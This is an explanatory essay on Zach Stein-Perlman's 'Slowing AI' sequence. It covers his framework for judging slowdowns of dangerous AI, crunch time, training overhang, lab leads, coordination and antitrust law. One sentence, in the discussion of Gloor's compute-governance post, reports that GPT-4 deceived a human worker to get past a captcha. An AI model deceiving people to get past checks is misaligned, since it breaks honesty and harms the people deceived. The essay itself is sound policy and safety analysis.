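# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Slowing AI" sequence and its framework for judging slowdowns

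## What the sequence is and how "Foundations" is built

*Slowing AI* is a sequence of nine posts on whether and how to slow progress in artificial intelligence. Zach Stein-Perlman published it between April and September 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people who worry about advanced AI hold much of their debate. Two of the posts also appeared on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Stein-Perlman was working at the time for AI Impacts, a research organisation that supported the project, and later ran AI Lab Watch, a site about what AI companies do for safety. The sequence focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Slowing AI" always means slowing dangerous AI, meaning AI that could cause such a catastrophe. In the central post, "Slowing AI: Foundations", Stein-Perlman argues that slower progress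 toward dangerous AI is good, all else equal, and then considers the many ways all else may not be equal.

Until shortly before the sequence, few people in this community had defended slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction from AI had "dismissed and ignored" the option of actively slowing it. According to Grace, they would try to design a safe machine capable of taking over the world, but call it unrealistic to ask anyone to stop building unsafe ones. Grace's firmest view was that this double standard of ambition is a mistake. Grace was less firm about whether anyone should slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think a good deal before dismissing the option.

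Grace backed this up with examples of ordinary restraint. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although no explicit agreement between countries stops them. These cases undercut the idea that every valuable technology gets built at full speed, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that several rich companies and more than one government want. Grace partly concedes this for weapons, wondering whether nuclear and biological arms "just aren't useful".

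Grace also collected people's reasons for not pursuing the subject, and two of them appear in Stein-Perlman's framework. The blogger Scott Alexander had raised the worry that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless ones would reach dangerous AI first. Others thought safety work is most valuable just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best plan might be to get close to that point quickly and then stop. Stein-Perlman treats both as things to check about any particular slowdown, not as grounds for dropping the subject.

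In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, though Alexander later called the letter a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Stein-Perlman shared the letter on the EA Forum on 29 March, and "Foundations" appeared less than three weeks later. It covers what would make any given slowdown help or hurt, whereas the public argument by then was about one particular pause.

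### The nine posts

Stein-Perlman ranks the posts by quality and is blunt about it. Three are "important":

- *Slowing AI: Reading list* (17 April 2023) collects past and current research that could inform the subject.
- "Slowing AI: Foundations" (17 April) sets out the considerations, the variables and the frames. Stein-Perlman considers it by far the best source on these.
- "How to think about slowing AI" (17 September) is a short introduction that cuts the variables down to four and applies them to some scenarios.

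Three more are "good":

- *Cruxes for overhang* (14 September) concerns the worry that a limit on training will only lead to a burst of faster progress later. A crux is a question whose answer would change one's conclusion. An overhang is how far leading labs could quickly raise capabilities, mainly through larger training runs, if they wished to and the rules let them.
- *Slowing AI: Crunch time* (spring 2023) concerns the period shortly before labs deploy critical systems, when safety work is plausibly worth most. A critical system is one whose deployment would cause an existential catastrophe if the system were misaligned (that is, if it pursued goals its developers did not intend), or could prevent others from causing one if it were aligned.
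- *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (10 September) is about how much American regulation would slow American labs relative to foreign ones, and how bad that would be.

And three are "bad":

- *Slowing AI: Interventions* (18 April) is a brainstormed list of levers and possible actions.
- "Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal lab behavior" (9 May) sketches what Stein-Perlman would do in charge of a leading lab.
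- "Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal US behavior" (9 May) does the same for the American government.

The low marks are fair. Stein-Perlman introduces *Interventions* as "underdeveloped" and meant to prompt conversations, and he says its main list is poorly organised and not an endorsement of the items on it. The two "Stopping" posts are unfinished drafts that open by referring readers to the reading lists instead. These three posts are where the framework would have had to turn into advice, so the sequence is better at explaining what to consider than at recommending what to do.

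### Twenty-two variables

"Foundations" bases its method on the observation that slowing AI is "not monolithic". Stein-Perlman expects "some possible interventions to be bad and some to be great", so a general verdict for or against slowing AI would have little use.

In *Crunch time*, Stein-Perlman compares two policies that both delay dangerous AI but affect labs differently. A temporary ban on training runs larger than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of the computation used to train a model) holds back the frontier labs while the others catch up. A policy that raises the price of compute, the computing power used in training, slows all labs roughly alike. Counting only the delay would miss this difference. The ban is an example of differential slowing, which means slowing some actors or kinds of AI more than others.

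"Foundations" therefore has 22 variables on which to judge an intervention. They fall into six groups:

- Time. This covers how long it will be until labs deploy critical systems, how much of that period is crunch time, and whether a slowdown leaves an overhang behind it.
- Who leads. What matters here is how seriously the labs at the front take safety and which countries they are in. Multipolarity is the sequence's word for how many labs are near the frontier and how small the gaps between them are. Lead time is how long a follower would need to reach the point where the leader is now.
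- Attitudes and coordination. An intervention can bring labs, governments and researchers closer to an accurate view of the risk, or push them further from it. It can also make labs more or less able to agree to hold back.
- Safety work. Delay is worth more if people use it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or for governance. It also helps if labs have time to pay the alignment tax: the extra time, money or performance it costs to make a particular system safe.
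- Kinds of AI. A slowdown can fall on the risky lines of research, on the harmless ones, or on both.
- Side risks. People might misuse AI to catastrophic effect, and there are existential risks that have nothing to do with AI. Some of the people Grace argued with thought advanced AI would reduce those other risks enough to be worth having soon.

Stein-Perlman admits that the variables overlap and that a graph might represent them better than a list. For example, according to *Crunch time*, preserving lead time helps leading labs slow down later, makes it easier for them to coordinate, and may reduce racing. A policy that uses up the leaders' lead would therefore score badly on lead time, crunch time, coordination and racing, and a reader who added up the scores would count much the same harm four times. In a graph, lead time would be one node with arrows to the others, so the reader could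 count the harm once. But whoever drew the graph would have to say how strong each arrow is, and nobody knew that for most of them.

A second weakness of such a long list is that it doesn't help when a slowdown would improve some variables and worsen others. Stein-Perlman seems to have recognized this, because "How to think about slowing AI", published five months later, keeps only four variables and calls them crucial. These are the time until labs deploy critical systems, the length of crunch time, the safety level of the labs that develop those systems, and the propensity to coordinate or avoid racing. Most of the omitted variables affect one of these four, but the side risks do not, so a reader who worries mainly about misuse, for example, would need to add them back.

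### Only the risky kinds

Grace had counted a general slowdown in AI progress, such as a drop in funding might cause, as one form of slowing dangerous AI. Stein-Perlman's target is narrower. The US draft lists robotics, autonomous vehicles, image generation and some medical uses as examples of AI that "isn't very dangerous". *Interventions* lists large language models, reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward) and models that need a lot of compute as "perhaps" the likelier sources of danger.

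One reason for the narrower target is that delaying a harmless medical tool gives up its benefits without improving safety. A narrower target also allows options that a general slowdown rules out, since money and researchers can move from risky work to safer work. *Interventions* includes policies that would hinder only the riskier systems, so that labs switch to others, and efforts to make researchers less keen on work that adds to the risk.

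All this depends on telling which lines are risky, and Stein-Perlman had no settled answer. In August 2023 Stein-Perlman asked LessWrong readers, "Which possible AI systems are relatively safe?" and "Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?" Separating risky systems from safe ones by application looks hard, because a general-purpose model can do both harmless and worrying jobs. A training-compute threshold is easier to enforce, but compute is only a proxy for danger.

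### Frames that pull apart

"Foundations" uses eleven frames, which are ways of stating the problem that draw attention to some interventions and make others seem irrelevant. Stein-Perlman thinks "slowing AI" is "often a bad conceptual handle for the true goal", which is closer to slowing AI while extending crunch time, focusing on the risky kinds of AI, promoting various side goals, and "lots more nuances or something". That is too much to hold in mind at once, and each frame covers part of it.

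One frame is extending crunch time, which means getting as many months as possible in the last stretch before critical systems, even if that means less delay today. A leading lab that slows down now may lose its lead and any influence over how fast the last stretch goes. So in Stein-Perlman's draft on labs, the ideal lab gets ready to slow down later. It shares little that would speed up careless rivals, and it prepares to coordinate with other labs. The draft credits OpenAI's "stop-and-assist" clause as a first step. In that clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI before it did. In *Interventions*, Stein-Perlman is also "tentatively excited" about last-minute coordination, which alarming demonstrations and a clearer view of the situation might make possible.

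Aiming to prevent risky training runs, rather than to extend crunch time, leads to different policies. The draft on the US government starts from the aim of keeping catastrophic systems out of the world until people know how to make them safe. One could stop labs from developing such systems, stop labs from deploying them, or make the world resilient enough to survive their deployment. Stein-Perlman finds the first most promising. Ideally, auditors would test every large training run and shut down any that failed. But in 2023 good tests did not exist, and the only known way to make an AI safe was to keep it too weak to cause a catastrophe. A cruder option is a ceiling on training compute, and one version in the draft starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and doubles every year. A ceiling prevents the largest runs, but it conflicts with the aim of extending crunch time because it binds the leading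 labs first and lets the rest catch up.

Another frame in "Foundations" gives four reasons why labs would go faster than is good for the world: ignorance, externalities, culture and racing. A lab may not know how dangerous its work is. It may know, but others would bear most of the harm it risks, which economists call an externality. Its researchers may belong to a culture that rewards publishing and being first. Or it may expect a rival to continue whatever the lab does.

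*Interventions* lists possible remedies for each cause. Advocacy and model evaluations (tests of what a system can do and how it behaves) address ignorance. Liability for harm addresses externalities. Making safety more prestigious and publishing less would change the culture. Shared safety standards address racing, as do audits and whistleblower protections, which let labs check on each other without trusting each other.

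A wrong diagnosis could waste a lot of effort. If racing is the cause, a lab may not slow down even when it is completely convinced of the danger. Racing is also the cause Stein-Perlman understood least. In a footnote in *Interventions*, he concedes that it is not obvious why a lab would slow down if and only if doing so made others slow down, although people discussing races often assume that it would.

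The word "stopping" in the titles of the two drafts reflects a similar shift of viewpoint. A strategist comparing policies can think in degrees of slowing, while a lab or a government more naturally sets out to stop something. Stein-Perlman also warns that, in every frame, what an actor ideally ought to do can differ from what outsiders should push it to do. Someone with a lot of control over an unsafe lab should perhaps make it safer, but someone with only a little influence might do better to slow that lab relative to the others.

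### The reading list and the state of the field

The reading list is ordered roughly by priority, both between headings and within them. It begins with works on slowing AI as such, including Grace's essay. A long section on particular interventions follows, with subheadings for making the risk clear to labs and researchers, transparency and coordination, compute governance (controlling AI through the chips it needs), standards, regulation, publication practices, safer paths, and the levers that different actors hold. The remaining sections are on racing and coordination, technological restraint, miscellaneous works, and people. Stein-Perlman had read about half of the works, and warns that many of those on racing may be "off-point or bad".

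Much of the list was unavailable to newcomers. Three of the ten entries under the first heading are drafts or unpublished papers. The entry for whistleblowing is a single unpublished piece, the one for coordination proposals is "Probably private docs", and "Regulation" has only an ellipsis under it. Coordination among labs is one of the most important considerations in the framework, yet readers could not check whether anyone had worked out how labs would agree to slow down. Compute governance was better covered, with several public works. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring compute appears both there and under auditing.

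Stein-Perlman writes in the list that there was "little research focused on whether or how to slow AI progress", and little on narrower questions such as how multipolarity among labs affects existential risk, or how misuse and risks from outside AI change the case for slowing. The list of people begins with "there are no experts on slowing AI", then gives a dozen or so names, Stein-Perlman's first, of people it might help to talk to. A footnote adds that those who choose to think and write about slowing AI are probably a little more optimistic about it than others.

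## What extra time is worth, and whether a pause would keep it

"Foundations" bases its case for slowing AI on Stein-Perlman's expectation that powerful AI would arrive "substantially sooner than I would prefer". An extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe if people use it well. Researchers can do more alignment work, governments and labs can agree on rules, and more of the people who build AI can come to understand the danger. "Foundations" also makes a stronger claim, that a month shortly before critical systems arrive is worth more than a month now. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, and it affects when a slowdown should happen.

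### What people could do with the time

A year of delay doesn't automatically add a year of safety work, because slowing AI may also slow alignment research. A commenter on "Foundations" objected that if both slow by the same amount, the delay is useless. That goes a little too far, since people can also use the time to make sense of AI and govern it.

Awareness of the risk doesn't automatically lead to action either. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Stein-Perlman co-wrote, 69% wanted AI safety research to get more priority, up from 49% in 2016. He considered these answers surprisingly favourable to safety, but clearly not enough to change much.

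He put more hope in warning signs, meaning events or processes that make many people worry about AI accidents. A slowdown gives these more time to happen before the stakes are highest. But an event that makes AI look powerful without making it look dangerous may backfire by attracting more investment. Others have no effect. In 2022 researchers showed that drug-discovery software could design toxic molecules, which Stein-Perlman thought should have been a strong warning about misuse, but as far as he knew, it changed nothing.

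### What waiting costs

Delay increases the side risks described in "Foundations", because it gives misuse of weaker AI and dangers unrelated to AI, such as a war between great powers, more time to do harm before powerful AI could help with either. *How to think about slowing AI* ignores these risks, so its conclusions are a little too favourable to delay.

Stein-Perlman leaves out the benefits that people now alive would lose in a slowdown. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for early work on existential risk, considers only these people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability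 x of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, meaning x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

That model allows only two options, launching now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future or who wouldn't gamble their present life for a much longer one.

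These results depend heavily on the death rate. In Bostrom's models, one person in 40 dies each year. If a launch today had an 80% chance of going well, waiting another year would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by about two percentage points. But the actual death rate is about 0.8% a year (170,000 deaths a day in a population of about eight billion), a third of the rate in the models. At that rate, the year would have to cut the risk by just over half a percentage point. So the models seem to overstate the harm of short delays about threefold. Bostrom also finds that better medicine without superintelligence would justify waiting longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is.

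Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls arguing for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But one can reject Bostrom's conclusion and still count the deaths against delay. They matter less to someone who shares the sequence's focus on existential risk, because that view gives great weight to future generations. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk.

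Bostrom and Stein-Perlman agree that time late in development is especially valuable. Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a fully capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and get its help. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment. In some of his scenarios, the best plan even involves speeding up at first. So the value of late time supports slowing down today only if total time matters too.

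### Is time worth more near the end?

Stein-Perlman gives several reasons for thinking so. Researchers will have more powerful models to study, people will understand the situation better, and governments and labs may be more ready to act. Labs will also have more time for the extra work of aligning a particular critical system (the "alignment tax").

In the comments on *How to think about slowing AI*, one reader asked for criteria, not yet met, that would show when crunch time had begun, but nobody supplied any. Stein-Perlman expected to predict crunch time "decently well" about a year ahead by noticing nearly dangerous capabilities, but didn't say which ones. A year might be enough for a few labs to carry out an agreement they had already prepared, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

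Others doubt that there will be a usable warning. *Stop AI Now* compares AI development to a train heading into fog, where a cliff may be anywhere and anyone who waits to see the edge will stop too late. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof writes that people may be unsure whether they are in a critical window while they are in it. Staying in that window longer also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and other developers more time to reproduce its abilities. Extra months near the end are therefore worth having only if people do useful work in them.

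Greg Colbourn, another commenter, thought crunch time had already begun, "doubly so post GPT-4". Stein-Perlman replied that he meant a period shortly before critical systems when alignment research is much more productive, and that it didn't seem to have arrived. Defining crunch time partly by research productivity makes the disagreement harder to settle, because critical systems could be close without research getting any easier. That is roughly what Colbourn feared. He saw some chance that the next generation of models would be critical, while interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, were still working on models the size of GPT-2 or smaller.

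In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) goes through Stein-Perlman's signs of crunch time and finds most of them already present. Policymakers had started to listen after ChatGPT, and might listen less later. Strategic clarity comes by degrees and may never be complete. GPT-4 had deceived a human worker to get past a captcha, and Gloor thought more complex plans seemed only a few gradual improvements away. He adds that nobody can stay in crunch time indefinitely, because algorithms improve even when compute doesn't. Part of any extra time therefore has to come from slowing down earlier. I think this is the best reason not to save all the slowing for the end, and it holds even if crunch time is easy to recognise.

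It is also uncertain how much more productive alignment research would become. Another commenter thought it far-fetched that new systems would ever help with the harder parts, because people can't delegate well to assistants whose work they don't know enough to judge.

Gloor had the same worry about delegation, but he granted that GPT-3 had made new kinds of alignment experiments possible. He guessed that most alignment researchers would expect better models to make their work easier but would disagree about how much. If so, time near the end is worth more for some alignment work, but perhaps not for the hardest part.

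### Overhang in numbers

A pause is worth less if labs make up the lost progress afterwards. In *Cruxes for overhang*, on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a year's pause delays everything after it by a year. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and labs catch up to it when the pause ends. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where.

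An illustration in "Foundations" makes the difference easy to calculate. By default, a lab would multiply the compute in its largest training run by 10 every year, but a policy lets it only double. Suppose the policy lasts two years and then ends:

| Scenario | After year 2 | After year 3 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100x | 1,000x | 10x |
| Cap, then no catch-up | 4x | 40x | 10x |
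| Cap, then halfway catch-up | 4x | 200x | 50x |
| Cap, then full catch-up | 4x | 1,000x | 250x |

("Halfway" here means halfway in orders of magnitude.)

Now suppose critical systems need 1,000 times the original compute and crunch time starts at 100 times. Without a cap, the lab reaches critical systems after three years, and crunch time lasts 12 months. With a cap and no catch-up, the lab reaches them 1.4 years later, and crunch time still lasts 12 months. With a cap and full catch-up at a steady rate, the lab still reaches them after three years, but crunch time shrinks to five months, so the cap causes no delay and removes seven of the most valuable months.

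Full catch-up is unlikely, though, because the old curve partly depended on progress that the cap prevented. Labs learn from each training run how to do the next, so a very large run goes better for a lab that did a somewhat smaller one a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, produce useful data and speed up research. A paused lab gets less of all this. Frightening capabilities may also lead the public or governments to hold AI back, but Stein-Perlman thinks these effects speed up progress on balance.

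Overhang also does harm only if labs evade a limit or the limit ends suddenly, whether because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. *Cruxes for overhang* therefore advises anyone who proposes a ceiling to plan what comes after it, such as safety tests during large training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. Some ways of slowing AI, such as raising the cost of compute or getting labs to publish less, create no overhang, so repealing them would not cause a sudden jump in progress.

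### Would labs really catch up?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in a debate on the EA Forum in September 2023. Belrose thought alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable, and expected that a pause would eventually end and release a burst of rapid progress. Stein-Perlman partly agreed, but thought a burst was less likely than Belrose did, and that it would be smaller and less harmful. He guessed that labs would get sharply diminishing returns from training runs more than about a hundred times larger than earlier ones, or would struggle to make so many chips work together.

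He also gave more weight to total time, and would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, partly because he was more optimistic than Belrose about the usefulness of current alignment research. That is reasonable, but it is in some tension with the claim that time near the end is worth much more, since the more useful current research is, the less there is to gain by saving the slowdown for later.

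Stein-Perlman also replied that some pauses could last until AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at about the human level. If governments capped training just below that level, labs would reach it through better algorithms and by using more compute to run their models. Lifting the cap wouldn't cause a burst of progress, because labs would reach AGI while it was still in place. But the cap wouldn't prevent dangerous AI, so this reply answers the overhang objection without showing that such a pause would be safe.

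History offers limited evidence on catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. It looks for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend while some key input kept improving, and rapid growth then brought progress back to the trend. It finds no good example.

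The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after an outside interruption. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engines kept improving. The record rose very fast for two years after a jet-powered car first broke it in 1963, but it didn't quite get back to the trend. Optical cables did return to their old trend, but technical difficulties had caused that interruption, not outside events.

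AI Impacts concludes that after a temporary pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than a faster one. It argues that bans rarely end completely, that investors and students lose interest in a banned field, and that suppliers invest less when a major customer stops buying. These reasons are plausible, but its search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than the number might suggest, because probably few of the technologies had both an outside interruption and an input that kept improving. The clearest case that had both, the land speed record, shows partial catch-up. Stein-Perlman had doubted that close analogues existed.

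*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans, and puts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the first group. But according to AI Impacts, strict guidelines replaced that moratorium, and the rules are still tighter than before it. So even a short moratorium needn't end in the sudden return to unrestricted work that the overhang argument assumes.

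*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023 and published later, argues more directly that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and infrastructure all at once, and that labs would have to rebuild much of this step by step. To leave safety researchers worse off, the burst of progress after a pause would also have to be faster than the last stretch would have been without one. If that stretch would have taken a couple of years, labs would need to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

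One commenter replied that the first training run after a three-year pause would be about 32,000 times larger in effect. The estimate assumes three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. It also assumes that algorithms would improve by the same factor and that spending would double every year. The result is too high because it counts one chip generation per year, while the two chips it starts from came out two years apart. At that pace, the same method gives about 500. Much of this growth would also have happened without a pause, only more gradually, but a 500-fold jump is still large. The commenter was right that demand for chips doesn't come only from training the biggest models. Another commenter thought a pause on just those models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

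### The missing billion-dollar run

In April 2023 Stein-Perlman estimated that the compute for a large language model's final training run cost about $40 million. The biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion, and he was confused that nobody had done a $1 billion run. If labs could spend far more than they do, an overhang already exists, even without a pause.

Some people concluded that labs should do bigger training runs early, to leave less room for a sudden jump later. Gloor replied that this works only if transformative AI (AI that changes the world drastically) arrives after labs have raised their spending as far as they will. If it arrives while spending is still rising, bigger runs now mostly bring it sooner.

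Large amounts of compute take time to get, which partly explains the puzzle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a lab can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but needs about six months to buy up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors also prefer to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next one.

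Spending has since grown a lot. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. Labs use this equipment for years, so a single training run accounts for only part of its cost. If a $10 billion cluster lasts four years, a run that occupies all of it for three months uses up about $600 million of hardware, which is close to the cost of the run Stein-Perlman was missing.

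A 250-fold jump in compute within a year looks impossible for a lab that has to build the hardware first. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. But a cap on training runs wouldn't stop a lab from building data centres to serve its customers. If its hardware grew 2.2-fold a year, it would have almost five times as much after two years, and could move a larger share of it to training on the day the cap ended. Limits on chips or data centres would leave much less hardware available when they ended, so such a pause would keep more of the time it gained.

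## How slowing changes which labs and countries lead

A slowdown that gains plenty of time can still do harm if it lets a less careful lab build the first critical systems. "Foundations" warns against slowing safer labs more than others and against raising multipolarity, which means bringing more labs near the frontier or shrinking the gaps between them.

### Safer labs and leading labs

In Stein-Perlman's view, a "safer" lab could still build the system that causes a catastrophe, but he expects it to be more willing than other labs to hold back in crunch time, accept the sacrifices needed to make a critical system safe, and take care over deployment. A voluntary standard that only careful labs follow would therefore tend to leave the riskiest decisions to the labs that ignored it.

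Stein-Perlman wants few labs at the frontier for several reasons. Close competition probably speeds up progress, and it makes a lab less willing to spend months making a system safe while a rival catches up. Having more labs also means that more of them must agree before all of them can slow down. Each additional lab that can build a critical system adds another chance for a single careless decision to cause a catastrophe. If each lab independently had a 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 14% with three labs and 40% with ten.

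The first two of these reasons depend on how labs respond to rivals, and *Slowing AI: Crunch time* acknowledges that it is unclear how racing works. The arithmetic about careless labs doesn't depend on racing, but it assumes that labs' mistakes are independent, which would not be fully true of real labs.

Stein-Perlman uses "multipolar" to describe how many labs there are, including in the years before powerful AI exists. Other writers use it for a world with several powerful AI systems, or several actors that AI has made powerful. Someone could want several powerful actors in the long run, to keep each other in check, and still want only a few labs racing to build the first critical system.

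The two warnings conflict if the leading lab is careless. Slowing that lab would help safer labs but also narrow the gaps between frontier labs. In 2023 Stein-Perlman saw little conflict, because the leaders (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and maybe Anthropic) "luckily" seemed to be both safety-conscious and American. If that was luck, even a perfectly uniform slowdown has a downside, because it gives other labs more time to overtake the current leaders, and the new leaders would probably be less careful.

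### How a lead gets used up

Slowing AI now mostly doesn't make it harder to slow AI later. According to *Crunch time*, policies that slow dangerous AI today would mostly make similar policies more likely in future. A leading lab's head start over its competitors is an exception, because the lab can use it only once.

Suppose a lab is twelve months ahead and pauses for nine months while its followers carry on. It then has three months of lead left. If it later comes close to building a critical system, it can spend those three months on safety before a rival overtakes it. Without the earlier pause it could have spent twelve. The lead allows twelve months of delay either way, so the lab should save it if time just before the critical system is worth more than time now.

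This example assumes that followers don't slow down when the leader does. But labs learn from each other's published research, released products and leaks, so a pause by the leader may slow the followers too. If followers move at half speed during the nine months, they gain four and a half months, and the leader keeps a lead of seven and a half. In general, a lead of *L* months shrinks to *L* − *sP* after a pause of *P* months, where *s* is the followers' speed as a fraction of normal.

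When the leading lab slows down, a follower that is a year behind may not slow much until it gets close to the frontier, because it can still learn from a year of the leader's earlier work. Publishing less would help preserve a lead, because followers gain more from other labs' ideas than leaders do.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the leading labs are. One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing AI worried less about multipolarity, believing that the leading labs were far ahead and that powerful AI might be only ten years away. Stein-Perlman had similar timelines, with a 50% chance of human-level AI within nine years, but thought the leaders were only slightly ahead of Meta, Inflection and others.

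### Coordination and antitrust law

If the leading labs slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others. "Foundations" compares parts of AI development to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Stein-Perlman's version, a lab might not want to slow down alone but would rather have everyone slow down than nobody.

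That description also fits a stag hunt, a game in which each player is happy to cooperate if the others will. If labs are in a stag hunt, they mainly need good evidence that the others are slowing down, which audits could provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by cheating even when it is sure everyone else is complying, so an agreement also needs penalties.

Stein-Perlman expects coordination to be easier when the leading labs are few, trust each other, and are in the same country or allied ones. Being in one country helps partly because a single government can regulate them all. He was unsure in 2023 how much antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would hinder coordination.

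That uncertainty led to a lawsuit in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

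*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides by itself to slow down. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Stein-Perlman wants coordination because of that pressure, so the plaintiffs would allow only unilateral slowing, which he expects labs to avoid.

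Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman thought the work could begin without one. In the first official reaction, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect existing companies from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response from the administration.

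This suspicion is hard to answer within the framework, because Stein-Perlman wants few labs at the frontier and wants the leaders to keep their lead. Competition authorities exist largely to prevent that sort of outcome. Having only a few leading firms makes an agreement feasible, but it also makes the agreement look more like a cartel.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a separate bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

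Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the FTC or the Justice Department. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another warned that a Supreme Court decision arguably prevents the agencies from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefits. If that is right, an agreement to slow down is especially hard to defend, because its main benefit is safety. Agreements on shared tests or security practices restrict competition much less. Guidance would offer limited protection, because customers could still sue even if the agencies had no objection to an agreement.

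### When American regulation costs too much of the lead

A government can slow all its labs at once without antitrust trouble, but then foreign labs may catch up. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* breaks this worry into smaller questions, with "China" often standing for any foreign country. One can work through them as a decision tree:

1. Does the rule slow American labs? Reporting incidents or clarifying who is liable for harm wouldn't, while strict limits on large training runs would. If labs already do what a rule requires, it costs them no speed but adds little safety. It may still make less careful labs improve and stop the leaders from getting much worse.
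2. Would foreign labs slow down too? Stein-Perlman thinks China is very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. But the United States might be able to enforce some of them abroad, and foreign labs that rely on American research would slow down to some extent anyway.
3. Could foreign labs catch up? This depends on how far behind they are, and on whether the United States and its allies can deny them compute. Export controls would have to be strong and well enforced, and they might have to cover rented cloud computing as well as chips. China's commitment to frontier AI matters too.
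4. Could an American lab move abroad to escape the rule? If so, the rule could lose its effect even if no foreign lab caught up.
5. How bad would it be if foreign labs took the lead? Stein-Perlman's impression was that leading American labs were "a lot" safer than leading Chinese ones. He thought Chinese control of powerful AI would be moderately worse, but that this mattered less than safety.
6. Would the rule last? The government might repeal it as the lead shrank. It might also have done better to use up the lead later, through a rule that took effect closer to critical systems.

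A rule raises a further problem if it slows American labs substantially while capable, less careful competitors carry on. Rules that slow nobody, or that slow foreign labs just as much, don't.

Stein-Perlman considered enforcement abroad and relocation particularly important and asked readers who knew about them to get in touch. One commenter thought relocation would depend on where companies can build very large data centres. The commenter suggested that Canada or Mexico might be suitable, but that Canada might well copy a reasonable American rule if Washington tried to persuade it. Another commenter expected China to steal whatever American labs developed. Someone replied that China often wouldn't need to, because some labs publish their research and share their models.

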